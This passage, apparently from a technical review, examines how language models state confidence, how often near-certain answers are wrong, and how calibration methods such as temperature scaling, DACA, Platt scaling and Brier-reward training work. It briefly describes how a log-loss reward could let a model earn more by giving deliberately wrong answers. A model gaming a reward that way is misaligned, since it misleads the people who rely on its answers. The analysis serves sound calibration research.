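The model was most confident on BoolQ, the question set where it had the highest error rate. Its confidence averaged 99.35 percent, but 15 percent of its answers were wrong, 23 times as many as that average implied. With an average that high, at most 6.5 percent of the answers could have had a confidence below 90 percent. Even if all of those were wrong, at least 9 percent of the answers with a confidence of 90 percent or more must have been wrong too. The error rate for these high-confidence answers is probably closer to the overall 15 percent.

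Some of the 378 errors may come from flaws in the test. BoolQ normally supplies a passage with each question, but the study left the passages out, which can make a question ambiguous. Eight of the eleven models scored between 83 and 86 percent, which may mean that they missed the same faulty questions. But even if two-thirds of the errors came from bad questions, 126 would remain, almost eight times the implied number. It was also possible to answer about as accurately without claiming near-certainty. OpenAI's o3 got 86 percent of the questions right with an average confidence of 83 percent.

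The four rows differ in how the models reported confidence as well as in difficulty. The models had to give one confidence figure for BoolQ, but a probability for every answer option in the other three sets. Considering the alternatives tends to lower confidence in the chosen answer. The study also kept only questions that all eleven models answered in a usable form, which cut the LSAT set from 230 questions to 86.

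The gap between confidence and accuracy was even larger on a fifth question set, HaluEval. Its questions come with prepared answers, about half of them false, and the prompt presented each answer as the model's own. On average, Claude Sonnet 4 rated these 1,790 answers 95.7 percent likely to be right, but only 52.1 percent were. The older Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave the same answers an average rating of 59.9 percent.

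Ghosh and Panday (2026), in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models*, report a similar result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which averaged 99.5 percent confidence and 80.9 percent accuracy on 6,000 questions. This is weak support, because the paper contains figures that can't be right. It gives a standard deviation of 16.1 points for Gemini's confidence, but numbers between 0 and 100 that average 99.5 can't have a standard deviation above about 7. Another model, Kimi K2, scored 6.6 percent on a four-option test, where guessing would score about 25 percent, probably because the grading program failed to recognize many right answers.

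### Confident predictions of real events

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* tests models on events that had not yet happened when they were trained, so they could not have memorized the answers. Its test, KalshiBench, has 300 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all settled over 46 days in October and November 2025.

The paper's error rates for confident predictions seem inconsistent. Its summary table gives error rates of 15 to 32 percent at confidence above 90 percent, but a more detailed table gives accuracies of 31 to 70 percent in the top confidence bin, which would mean error rates of 30 to 69 percent. In that bin, GPT-5.2 made 104 predictions with an average confidence of 95.9 percent and an accuracy of 33.7 percent.

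The column headed "accuracy" in the detailed table is mislabeled. It shows how often the event happened, not how often the model was right. The prompt asked each model to answer "yes" or "no" and then give the probability that the answer is "yes". For Claude Opus 4.5, multiplying the number of questions in each bin by the bin's "accuracy" and adding the results gives 121. That is the number of questions whose outcome was "yes", whereas Claude answered 208 correctly.

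GPT-5.2 also used the scale incorrectly. It answered "yes" to only 69 of the 300 questions but gave a figure of 50 or higher on 299 of them, so it was mostly rating the chance that its own answer was right instead of the chance of a "yes". As a result, a correct "no" with a figure of 95 counts as a large error in the detailed table. The same mistake inflated its expected calibration error (ECE), which the paper gives as 0.395, the worst of the five models. The paper's conclusion that extended reasoning makes calibration worse therefore doesn't follow from these results.

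The summary table is more reliable because it measures whether the model's own answer was right. In it, a 5 percent chance of "yes" also appears to count as 95 percent confidence in "no", since recalculating the average confidence of Claude and GPT-5.2 this way reproduces the published figures. The next table uses the summary table's results. The paper doesn't print the exact number of confident answers, so the number given is an upper limit from the top and bottom bins of the detailed table.

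| Model | Confident answers, at most | Share wrong above 90% confidence | Average confidence minus accuracy, all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49 | 14.7% | 9.4 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 56 | 20.8% | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 105 | 27.7% | 14.8 points |
| Kimi K2 | 99 | 31.1% | 12.3 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 112 | 32.4% | 16.0 points |

All five models were wrong more than 10 percent of the time when their confidence was above 90 percent, but the samples are too small to rank the models reliably. DeepSeek's error rate of 14.7 percent matches 5 errors in 34 answers, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 6 to 30 percent.

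Claude's top bin contains only its confident forecasts that something would happen, and 14 of those 20 came true. Claude also gave 36 events a chance below 10 percent, and 7 of them happened. In total, 13 of its 56 confident forecasts failed, or 23 percent, with an interval from 14 to 36 percent. Its average confidence in them was 94.6 percent, which implies three failures. Some events in the same few weeks were probably related, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger than this interval.

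### A phone model that is almost always certain

Error rates are much higher for some small models. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, tested Apple's on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters. Its average stated confidence on factual questions was 98.8 percent. Of 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80 percent, 2,161 (72 percent) were wrong.

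That figure is probably too high, because the grading program accepted only answers that matched the key after minor cleanup, so a correct answer worded differently could be marked wrong. A separate test didn't depend on matching. It used 110 questions built on false premises, such as a request for a property of something that doesn't exist, and the right response was to decline or point out the mistake. The model gave a confident answer to 69 percent of them. Three other small models did so for 7 to 26 percent.

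The model's stated confidence did not predict its errors, with an AUROC of 0.47, where 0.5 is chance. Pandey and colleagues also checked whether a user could spot the errors from the text. They measured 15 visible features of each answer, including its length, readability, hedging and stated confidence, and trained a classifier on them to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was only 0.55, which suggests that the style of an answer would help little, though a person who knows the subject could still notice that the answer is false.

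### The hard-easy effect

The error rate at a given confidence level depends heavily on how hard the questions are. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found the same pattern in language models. On the LSAT logic puzzles, Llama 3.1 70B averaged 90 percent confidence and got 38 percent right. On the SAT reading questions, it averaged 86 percent confidence and got 92 percent right.

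Ordinary question sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty. With LifeEval, their test about a person's age at death, the researchers could vary the difficulty alone by setting the margin of error to 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US government life tables give the true probability for any guess:

$$P=\sum_{i=g-r}^{g+r} S_i\,q_i$$

Here g is the guess and r is the margin. Sᵢ is the probability that someone who has reached the stated age lives to age i, and qᵢ is the probability that a person who reaches age i dies at that age. The researchers can therefore compare a model's confidence with an exact probability, without observing actual deaths or relying on an answer key that might be wrong.

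Widening the margin from one year to 20 raised the true probability from 9.6 to 92.0 percent, but the models' average confidence rose only from 34.2 to 80.5 percent, or about 0.56 points for each point of true probability. A straight line through these two results shows confidence matching the true probability at about 66 percent. The models are overconfident when the true probability is below that level and underconfident when it is above.

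A model can be too confident on hard questions without a general tendency toward overconfidence. Michael and colleagues explain that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, and that difficulty affects accuracy more directly than it affects confidence. If a model only partly detects that a question is hard, its confidence falls too little.

To compare models, the researchers used a coefficient that measures how much overconfidence rises with difficulty. They defined difficulty as 1 minus the probability of success with the best possible guess. The coefficient is 0 if overconfidence doesn't depend on difficulty, and it would be 1 for a model that guessed as well as possible but stated the same confidence on every question.

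| Model | Average confidence | Average true probability | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.996 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.604 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.327 |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.053 |

All five models guessed about equally well, so they differ almost entirely in their confidence. Claude Haiku 3's confidence hardly changed with the margin. GPT-4o was only five points overconfident on average, but it was considerably overconfident when margins were narrow and underconfident when they were wide. Among all eleven models, the coefficient averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six chat models.

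Part of that difference may come from models remembering the life tables, which are public. A check of the models' written reasoning found strong signs that DeepSeek-R1 used specific figures from the tables in 71.5 percent of its answers, but found none for Claude Haiku 3. On the 36 questions where o3 showed no such signs, its coefficient rose from 0.19 to 0.41, though that is a very small sample. Memory can't explain all of the difference, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no signs of using the tables and still had a coefficient of 0.18.

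Models can also be underconfident when the prompt gives them a suitable number for a guess, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did with 25 percent. In their hardest category, questions that nobody could answer without having been there, the human volunteer got only 28 percent right. Models often stated 25 percent confidence on these questions but were right considerably more often than that. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories.

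The paper on that test shows error rates at high confidence only in a chart, but Claude Opus 4.6's Brier score of 0.103 limits how many of its 600 answers could have been wrong at 90 percent confidence or more. Each such error adds at least 0.81 to the total before averaging, so there can be at most 76. The real number must be lower, since the less confident answers also add to the score.

If a model's answers at 95 percent confidence are right 98 percent of the time on easy questions, a developer can't assume the same for hard ones. The developer has to measure the error rate on questions like those the model will receive. Even a careful measurement can go out of date if users begin to ask harder questions.

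### Better calibration scores without better confidence

If an overconfident model becomes more accurate while its confidence stays the same, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, found that ECE fell as accuracy rose in four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025. They gave the models five question sets of varying difficulty and asked for a confidence with each answer. On the three harder sets, most stated confidences were above 85 percent. On SimpleQA, the hardest set, each model was right less than 40 percent of the time.

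They then compared each model's accuracy with its ECE across the five sets. The correlation was −1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, close to −1 for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, and −0.69 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A correlation of −1 doesn't show that Gemini's confidence was the same on every set, because a model whose confidence rose with accuracy, but by less, could have the same correlation as one whose confidence was constant. The correlations are also imprecise, with only five points per model.

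The study contains a clearer example of a score that improved while confidence rose. When Claude and o3-mini reasoned for longer on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the reported accuracy rose by 10.8 percent and the ECE fell by 5.5 percent. If both are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5.3 points, and calibration improved only because accuracy rose faster. On SimpleQA, where longer reasoning hardly helped accuracy, the ECE rose.

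Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at every reasoning length. On these questions, the ECE is the average confidence in the wrong answers, which rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between short and long reasoning. Longer reasoning therefore made the models more confident in their errors. This doesn't show that confidence became less informative, because confidence in right answers may have risen by as much or more.

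The same arithmetic applies to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions released in 2025. Its leaderboard lists each model's accuracy and calibration error. As models get more answers right, this error should fall even if their stated confidence stays the same. The sum of the two numbers gives a rough indication of whether confidence has changed. The sum is 90 for a model with 10 percent accuracy and a calibration error of 80 points, and also for one with 50 percent accuracy and an error of 40 points. The leaderboard's calibration error is a root-mean-square value, which is at least as large as the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so the sum is an upper limit on average confidence.

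The exam consists of questions that leading models of the time had failed to answer, which may also have made early models look worse. Even a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident on a test made up only of questions it had already got wrong. Newer models were not used to select the questions, so some of their improvement could come from this alone. SimpleQA has a similar bias because it includes only questions on which at least one GPT-4 answer was wrong.

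To settle whether models have become less overconfident on Humanity's Last Exam, developers would have to publish the model's average confidence with each score, and ideally the number of errors made at 90 percent confidence or higher. Accuracy and calibration error alone can't show whether near-certain answers have become more reliable.

### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

A model may be confident in a wrong answer because it learned something false, in which case its confidence accurately reflects its training text. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for a different kind of confident error, in which a model gives a wrong answer although it can produce the right one.

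The researchers first tested what each model knew. After three solved examples, the model answered a trivia question six times, once by always choosing the most probable token and five times by random sampling. The researchers counted the answer as known only if all six replies matched the answer key. They then repeated the question after a different introduction. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are taking a test on which they only need a passing grade, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes.

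When the model now gave a wrong answer, the researchers measured its certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. For each measure, they set the threshold for "certain" at the point that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40 percent of the wrong answers counted as certain.

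The 10 to 40 percent range may overstate how many errors were near-certain, because the threshold was sometimes low. For the base version of Mistral-7B, the threshold was a token probability of 0.5, and about 20 percent of the errors exceeded it. The evidence is stronger for the instruction-tuned version, where about 20 percent of the errors had a token probability of 0.9 or more. This fits the evidence that later training pushes high probabilities higher.

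To avoid counting right answers as errors, the researchers removed answers that contained a synonym of the correct one, differed from it by only a few letters, or shared most of its words. This eliminated 10 to 45 percent of the apparent errors. They also checked whether the confident errors were random noise. For Mistral's instruction-tuned version on one question set, the confident errors under the two introductions overlapped by 36 percent (shared errors divided by distinct errors), compared with 8 percent for equally large random selections of errors. Gemma 2 27B made confident errors at levels of certainty similar to or slightly higher than those of the 9-billion-parameter version.

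In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the work with more natural prompts, some of which only told the model to be accurate. After one such instruction, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer about the national animal of Greenland from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. Across three models and two question sets, the new prompts caused errors on 4 to 14 percent of the questions a model had answered correctly six times out of six. Between 9 and 43 percent of these errors were high-certainty.

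A model can give six right answers without firmly knowing the answer. The five random samples used a temperature of 0.5, which makes the model's favored answer more likely than it normally is. If there are two possible answers and the model normally gives the right one 75 percent of the time, it would give it 90 percent of the time at this temperature, and so pass the test about 59 percent of the time. But fewer than 6 percent of the questions had a mixture of right and wrong replies, so there can't have been many such borderline cases.

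The researchers also tested their distinction by steering the models' internal states toward those associated with right answers. This corrected 13 to 21 percent of errors on known questions, but only 5 to 7 percent of errors on questions the model had never answered correctly. Steering adds no facts, so the difference supports the claim that the model had access to the right answer for many of the known questions it got wrong.

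The figure of 9 to 43 percent is the share of a model's errors that it was certain about. The error rate among its certain answers can be much lower. For example, if a model knows the answers to 1,000 questions but gets 50 wrong after a new introduction, it might be certain about 10 of those 50 and about 760 of the 950 it gets right. Then 10 of its 770 certain answers are wrong, or 1.3 percent. If the model is still certain about 80 percent of its right answers, the lowest and highest figures in *HACK* would give error rates of about 0.4 and 8 percent. An error rate of 1.3 percent would make the model very overconfident if its confidence were 99.9 percent, but almost calibrated if it were 99 percent.

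These rates also apply only to questions the model can answer. In ordinary use, a model also gives confident answers to some questions it can't answer, so the overall error rate is likely to be higher.

### Why repeated answers don't expose these errors

Sampling the same question many times measures how strongly the model favors an answer, so it largely repeats the information in the token probabilities. If a model gives a wrong answer with a probability of 0.99, five samples will all contain that error 95 percent of the time, and at 0.999 this rises to 99.5 percent. More samples estimate the probability more precisely, but they don't add evidence about whether the answer is true.

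In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi and colleagues compared three ways of filtering out uncertain answers: sampling, the probability of the first token, and the average unpredictability of the output. All three let through a considerable share of the errors, and sampling let through the most.

In their test of Apple's model, Pandey and colleagues took five samples for each of 103 factual questions and accepted an answer only when the samples agreed closely enough. Of the 29 answers they accepted, 5 were wrong, or 17 percent (95 percent interval: 8 to 34 percent). Agreement was still a much better signal than the model's stated confidence.

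Changing the prompt exposes more errors than repeating it. Every error on a known question disappears under the original prompt by design, because a question counts as known only if the model answered it correctly all six times with that prompt. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues also compared the errors that different introductions caused in the same model. The overlap was between 0.29 and 0.47. If each introduction causes about the same number of errors, 45 to 64 percent of the errors under one also appear under another. A second introduction would therefore catch roughly a third to a half of the errors, but the two studies suggest that confident errors are among the more persistent ones.

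### What a second model adds

A different model can provide evidence that more samples from the same model can't, because it has learned from different data and makes partly different mistakes. Simhi and colleagues compared Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B in pairs, using questions that both models could answer. The overlap in their errors was only 0.09 to 0.16.

| Second answer comes from | Overlap in errors | Errors that appear both times (approximate) |
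|---|---|---|
| Same model, different introduction | 0.29–0.47 | 45–64% |
| Different model, same introduction | 0.09–0.16 | 17–28% |

When one model gets such a question wrong, the other usually gets it right, and their disagreement shows that at least one is wrong. However, the errors are not independent. If they were, the last figure would equal the second model's own error rate, which was 4 to 14 percent. The comparison covers all errors on known questions, and the overlap could be larger among the most confident errors.

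When two models disagree, the second may be the one that is wrong, so comparing their answers also flags some right answers from the first. On Natural Questions, the harder of the two question sets, the two models' knowledge overlapped by 0.64, so each model lacked about 22 percent of the answers the other had. Suppose the first model has the knowledge to answer 1,000 questions but gets 100 of them wrong. If the second model has the same error rate on questions it has the knowledge to answer, a comparison would flag at least 62 of the 100 errors. It would also flag about 260 of the 900 right answers, 198 because the second model lacks the answer and 62 because it has the knowledge but still answers wrongly.

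Roughly four out of five flags in this example would be false alarms, and someone would still have to check which model's answer was correct. Flagging can be worthwhile when confident errors do serious harm and answers are easy to check. A more accurate second model would produce fewer false alarms.

Agreement between two models is less informative when neither has learned the answer. Models are trained on much of the same text, so they can learn the same errors. In the audit of image benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they usually picked the same wrong option. Comparing their answers would miss those errors, however confident the models were.

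## Can confidence at the top of the scale be corrected?

Corrections work well on average but much less well at the top of the scale. Several methods cut a model's expected calibration error (ECE) by more than half, mainly by lowering its confidence, and some leave hardly any answers above 90 percent. Lower confidence stops a user from acting on false certainty but doesn't show which near-certain answers are wrong. Only methods that add information, through further training or extra queries to the model, can help identify those errors.

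### Temperature scaling

The standard correction for token probabilities is temperature scaling. An engineer takes a set of questions with known answers, finds the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on them, and divides the model's scores by that temperature. With only two options, this divides the log-odds by the temperature. The next table shows the effect of a mild temperature and of 2.5, the value that largely corrected the calibration of Anthropic's RLHF models in 2022.

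| Original probability | After a temperature of 1.5 | After a temperature of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81.2% | 70.7% |
| 99% | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.1% |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 97.5% |
| 99.999% | 99.95% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

At a temperature of 2.5 with two options, an answer needs an original probability of 99.999 percent to end up at 99 percent. The probability drops further when there are more options. If three rival options share the remaining 1 percent equally, 99 percent drops to about 76 percent.

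Temperature scaling leaves a probability of exactly 1 unchanged, which is a problem when the engineer has only rounded probabilities and not the scores they were computed from. In the bfloat16 format, the largest value below 1 is 99.6 percent. A temperature of 2.5 lowers it to 90.2 percent, but probabilities that were rounded up to 1 stay at 100 percent. The corrected model therefore gives no answers with confidence between 90.2 and 100 percent.

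In a two-way choice, temperature scaling never changes the ranking of answers by confidence, so AUROC stays the same. With more options, the ranking can shift a little because the scaled confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread, but the scaling still adds no evidence about which answers are right.

A single temperature that corrects the middle of the scale can also overcorrect the top. In the earlier example of preference training with β = 0.3, a temperature of 2.44 correctly lowers 96.7 percent confidence to 80 percent, but it lowers 99.96 percent to about 96 percent when the calibrated value is 99 percent. A program that accepts only answers with at least 99 percent confidence would then reject these answers, even though 99 percent of them are right.

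Errors in the answer key affect the fitted temperature too. Suppose a model gives every answer 99.9 percent confidence and is right 99.9 percent of the time, but 2.1 percent of the answers in the key are wrong, as in the MMLU comparison. The recorded accuracy is about 97.8 percent, so the best-fitting temperature is 1.8, which lowers the model's well-calibrated 99.9 percent confidence to 97.8 percent.

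Temperature scaling does reasonably well on average calibration scores. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it reduced the models' ECE on multiple-choice questions by 42 to 60 percent.

### A different temperature for each token

*Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) replaces the single temperature with one that depends on the context. A small added network predicts a temperature for each token from the model's last internal state. Most tokens in a reply are ordinary words, and a single temperature that suits them may be too low for the few tokens that carry a fact.

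The network was trained on general instructions and replies. The loss rewarded a high probability for the model's top-ranked token when that token matched the reply, and otherwise pushed the probabilities toward an even spread over the whole vocabulary.

| Model | Questions | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, one temperature | ECE, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
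| Llama 2 7B Chat | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| Qwen 7B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |

Because the temperature varies, this method can change how answers rank by confidence and so could improve discrimination, but it doesn't always. For Llama 2 13B on TriviaQA, the adaptive version had a slightly lower ECE than a single temperature, but its Brier score was worse (0.200 against 0.185) and no better than without correction.

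The researchers choose how to weight the two parts of the loss. Giving more weight to the even spread lowered the ECE on MMLU from 0.125 to 0.113 but hurt the results on TriviaQA. The loss alone therefore doesn't lead to the true probability, and a weighting that suits the middle of the scale could easily be wrong at 99 percent.

### Using the base model as a reference

Temperature scaling needs questions with known answers, which are expensive to obtain in fields such as medicine. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) avoid this need in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* by using the base model, which is usually better calibrated than its post-trained version. Their method, DACA, gives both models the same unlabeled questions and looks for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the base model's.

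Questions on which the two models choose different answers distort the temperature. Suppose a question has two options, and the post-trained model gives option A 95 percent while the base model gives it 30 percent. No temperature can push A below 50 percent, so the closest match is an infinite temperature, which makes both options equally likely. (The paper states a similar result for any number of options, but that result can fail with more than two, for example if the base model prefers the post-trained model's close second choice.) DACA therefore uses only questions on which the models agree.

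When the base and post-trained models agree on an answer, it is more likely to be right, so the base model's confidence is a slightly low target on those questions. Suppose a base model is 80 percent confident on 100 two-option questions and gets 80 right. The post-trained model agrees with it on 90, and 76 of those shared answers, or 84 percent, are correct. DACA would set the target at 80 percent. The error is small here, and lower accuracy on the other ten questions partly offsets it.

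On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 to 7.0 percent. OpenAI doesn't release GPT-4o's base model, so Luo and colleagues used the base version of Google's much smaller Gemma 3 12B instead. Two other small base models reduced the ECE to 7.8 and 8.0 percent.

A follow-up, *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also uses the questions on which the models disagree. On these questions, the two models' predictions stay similar through the early layers and then split sharply at one layer. The method, Dual-Align or DiCal, measures how the post-trained model's commitment to its answer is distributed over the layers after the split, and searches for a temperature that makes this pattern resemble the base model's. The next table gives the ECE on MMLU in percent.

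| Post-trained model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Temperature fitted with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

Ordinary temperature scaling with known answers did at least as well as Dual-Align in every row. Dual-Align does not need labeled questions, but it still produces a single temperature, with the same limits at the top of the scale. *SupportCal* (2026) extends the idea by checking answers against base models from several developers.

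None of these methods can make near-certain answers more reliable than the reference model's. If the base model is overconfident above 99 percent, a model matched to it will be too, and base models have hardly been tested in that range.

### A perfect score that says nothing

Platt scaling is the same logistic regression used earlier to correct exact 1s, with the raw confidence as its input. If b, the weight on that confidence, is close to zero, every answer gets almost the same corrected confidence.

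In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) show how good the resulting scores can look. They asked models to rate texts from 0 to 100 on qualities such as politeness, and to state the chance that each rating was within a set distance of the human rating. The next table shows GPT-5-mini's results for "dominance", the sense of control a text conveys.

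| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.624 | 0.527 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.351 | 0.251 |
| After Platt scaling | 0.005 | 0.130 |

An ECE of 0.005 is almost perfect, but the corrected confidence was no more useful than giving the overall accuracy as the confidence for every answer. A constant forecast of 50 percent always has a Brier score of 0.25, so temperature scaling had evidently moved nearly every confidence to about 50 percent. Its ECE of 0.351 then implies that GPT-5-mini's ratings were accurate about 15 percent of the time. A constant forecast of 15 percent would have a Brier score of 0.15 × 0.85, or 0.128, and Platt scaling got 0.130.

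Such a correction leaves no answers near the top of the scale. This helps anyone who would have trusted the original numbers, which averaged about 78 percent, but it doesn't help them find the good ratings.

Wang and colleagues call this "resolution collapse" and recommend temperature scaling because it preserves the order of the answers. Platt scaling also preserves the order as long as the slope b is positive, and temperature scaling collapsed the confidences here too, around the wrong value. The problem more likely comes from the raw confidence, because logistic regression makes b small when its input barely predicts which answers are right.

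Their case study shows the risk of trusting high confidence without correcting it. They used GPT-5-nano to rate about 4,000 sentences from Federal Reserve meeting minutes as favoring tighter or looser monetary policy, then related the ratings to changes in consumer prices. The slope was 0.086 with human labels and 0.048 with the model's labels. Keeping only sentences with a confidence above 90 lowered the slope to 0.026, further from the human result. The filter also changes which kinds of sentence remain, so rating errors may not explain the whole drop.

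Comparing the Brier score with accuracy × (1 − accuracy) is a quick way to detect this kind of correction. If the two are about equal and the ECE is near zero, the corrected confidence provides almost no information beyond the overall accuracy.

### Further training on questions with known answers

Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), the method of Xiao and colleagues, changes the model itself. They trained each of their four preference-trained models for five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using ordinary cross-entropy on the letter of the correct answer. This restores the penalty from pretraining, which is far larger for confident errors than for hesitant ones.

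| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

The models kept most of their gains from preference training. On UltraFeedback, a set of paired responses, all four picked the preferred response slightly more often after CFT than before.

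Xiao and colleagues explain when this should work by defining a critical accuracy, the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. Training can remove miscalibration from models below it ("calibratable") without lowering their accuracy, while models above it ("non-calibratable") must lose some accuracy to become calibrated. In their view, preference-trained models are usually calibratable, but heavy training for accuracy can make them non-calibratable.

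Xiao and colleagues' division describes their training runs better than it describes a general law. A model that is right 62 percent of the time could assign a probability of 62 percent to every answer it chooses, which would give an ECE of zero without changing its accuracy. So if a model can represent any set of probabilities, as their theorems assume, the critical accuracy is the highest accuracy possible. Real training may still fail to find such a solution, and Xiao and colleagues leave open where the critical accuracy lies.

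Models above the threshold were also trained on the text of the questions, with an added penalty for miscalibration. This raised their accuracy on similar questions to between 60 and 85 percent, with an ECE between 0.047 and 0.099. The large gains in accuracy did not carry over to a separate set of science questions, where these models did about as well as those trained with CFT.

The penalty could make calibration worse at the top of the scale. It sorts answers into equal-width bins by confidence and pulls the confidence of every answer in a bin toward that bin's accuracy. With ten bins, answers at 91 and 99.9 percent confidence fall in the same bin. If 95 percent of the answers in that bin are right, training pushes both toward 95 percent, even if the answers at 99.9 percent were right more often.

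In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on the penalty alone. It ended up guessing at random, with an accuracy of 25 percent and an ECE near zero.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state better confidence if the reward depends on the number it states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model reason, answer and then state a confidence q between 0 and 1. The reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus a Brier penalty:

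$$R=\begin{cases}1-(1-q)^2 & \text{if the answer is right}\\ -q^2 & \text{if the answer is wrong}\end{cases}$$

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals p. The first term grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss would undermine this second incentive. A model could give a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence and receive a reward of 0, while an honest attempt with a 50 percent chance of success would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. Deliberate errors would earn a higher reward than honest attempts whenever the chance of success was below about 65 percent. Damani and colleagues show that any bounded proper score can work with a suitable weight.

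Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires combining facts from two paragraphs. For two-thirds of the questions, one or both of those paragraphs were removed.

| Training | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Reward for correctness only | Six other sets | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
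| With Brier penalty | Six other sets | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model trained only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, as if it had stated 100 percent confidence every time. The Brier penalty changed this with almost no loss of accuracy. The new confidence was also informative. The model's Brier score on HotpotQA was 0.21, lower than the 0.235 that a constant forecast of 62.1 percent would have received.

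But this reward barely distinguishes 99 percent confidence from 99.9. If the true chance is 99 percent, stating 99.9 lowers the average reward by 0.009², or about 0.00008. Stating 60 percent when the true chance is 50 lowers it by 0.01, over a hundred times as much. Rewards also vary from answer to answer, because even at 99 percent a few answers are wrong. By a rough calculation, detecting the difference in average reward between stating 50 and 60 percent would take about 25,000 answers at each confidence, while detecting it between 99 and 99.9 would take about 48 million.

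The training algorithm can make this worse. Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, which magnifies tiny differences. If eight answers to a question are all right, with four stated at 99 percent confidence and four at 99.9, their rewards differ by only 0.0001, but after the division the answers at 99.9 get +1 and the others get −1. When each answer has a 99 percent chance of being right, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no error, so this pressure toward higher confidence would be frequent. Damani and colleagues used a modified version of GRPO, so their runs may not have had this problem.

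A limited form of log loss might give a stronger incentive. Suppose the model may state only confidences from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, and the log penalty has a weight of 0.14. The model still earns the highest average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right, but overstating 99 percent as 99.9 lowers the average reward by 0.002, about 24 times as much as under the Brier penalty. The number of answers needed to detect the difference falls from 48 million to about 67,000. It would take an actual training run to find out whether this works, and errors in the answer key would do more damage than under the Brier penalty.

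### Asking about the alternatives

Some methods leave the model unchanged and ask it more questions. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) starts from the observation that a model may accept almost any answer to a question it knows little about. For example, a model that doesn't know when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born may report 60 percent confidence in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60 percent confidence in 1990.

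Their method, DiNCo, has the model produce plausible alternatives to its answer and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

$$\text{normalized confidence}=\frac{f(c_0)}{\max\bigl(1,\;f(c_0)+\sum_c w(c)\,f(c)\bigr)}$$

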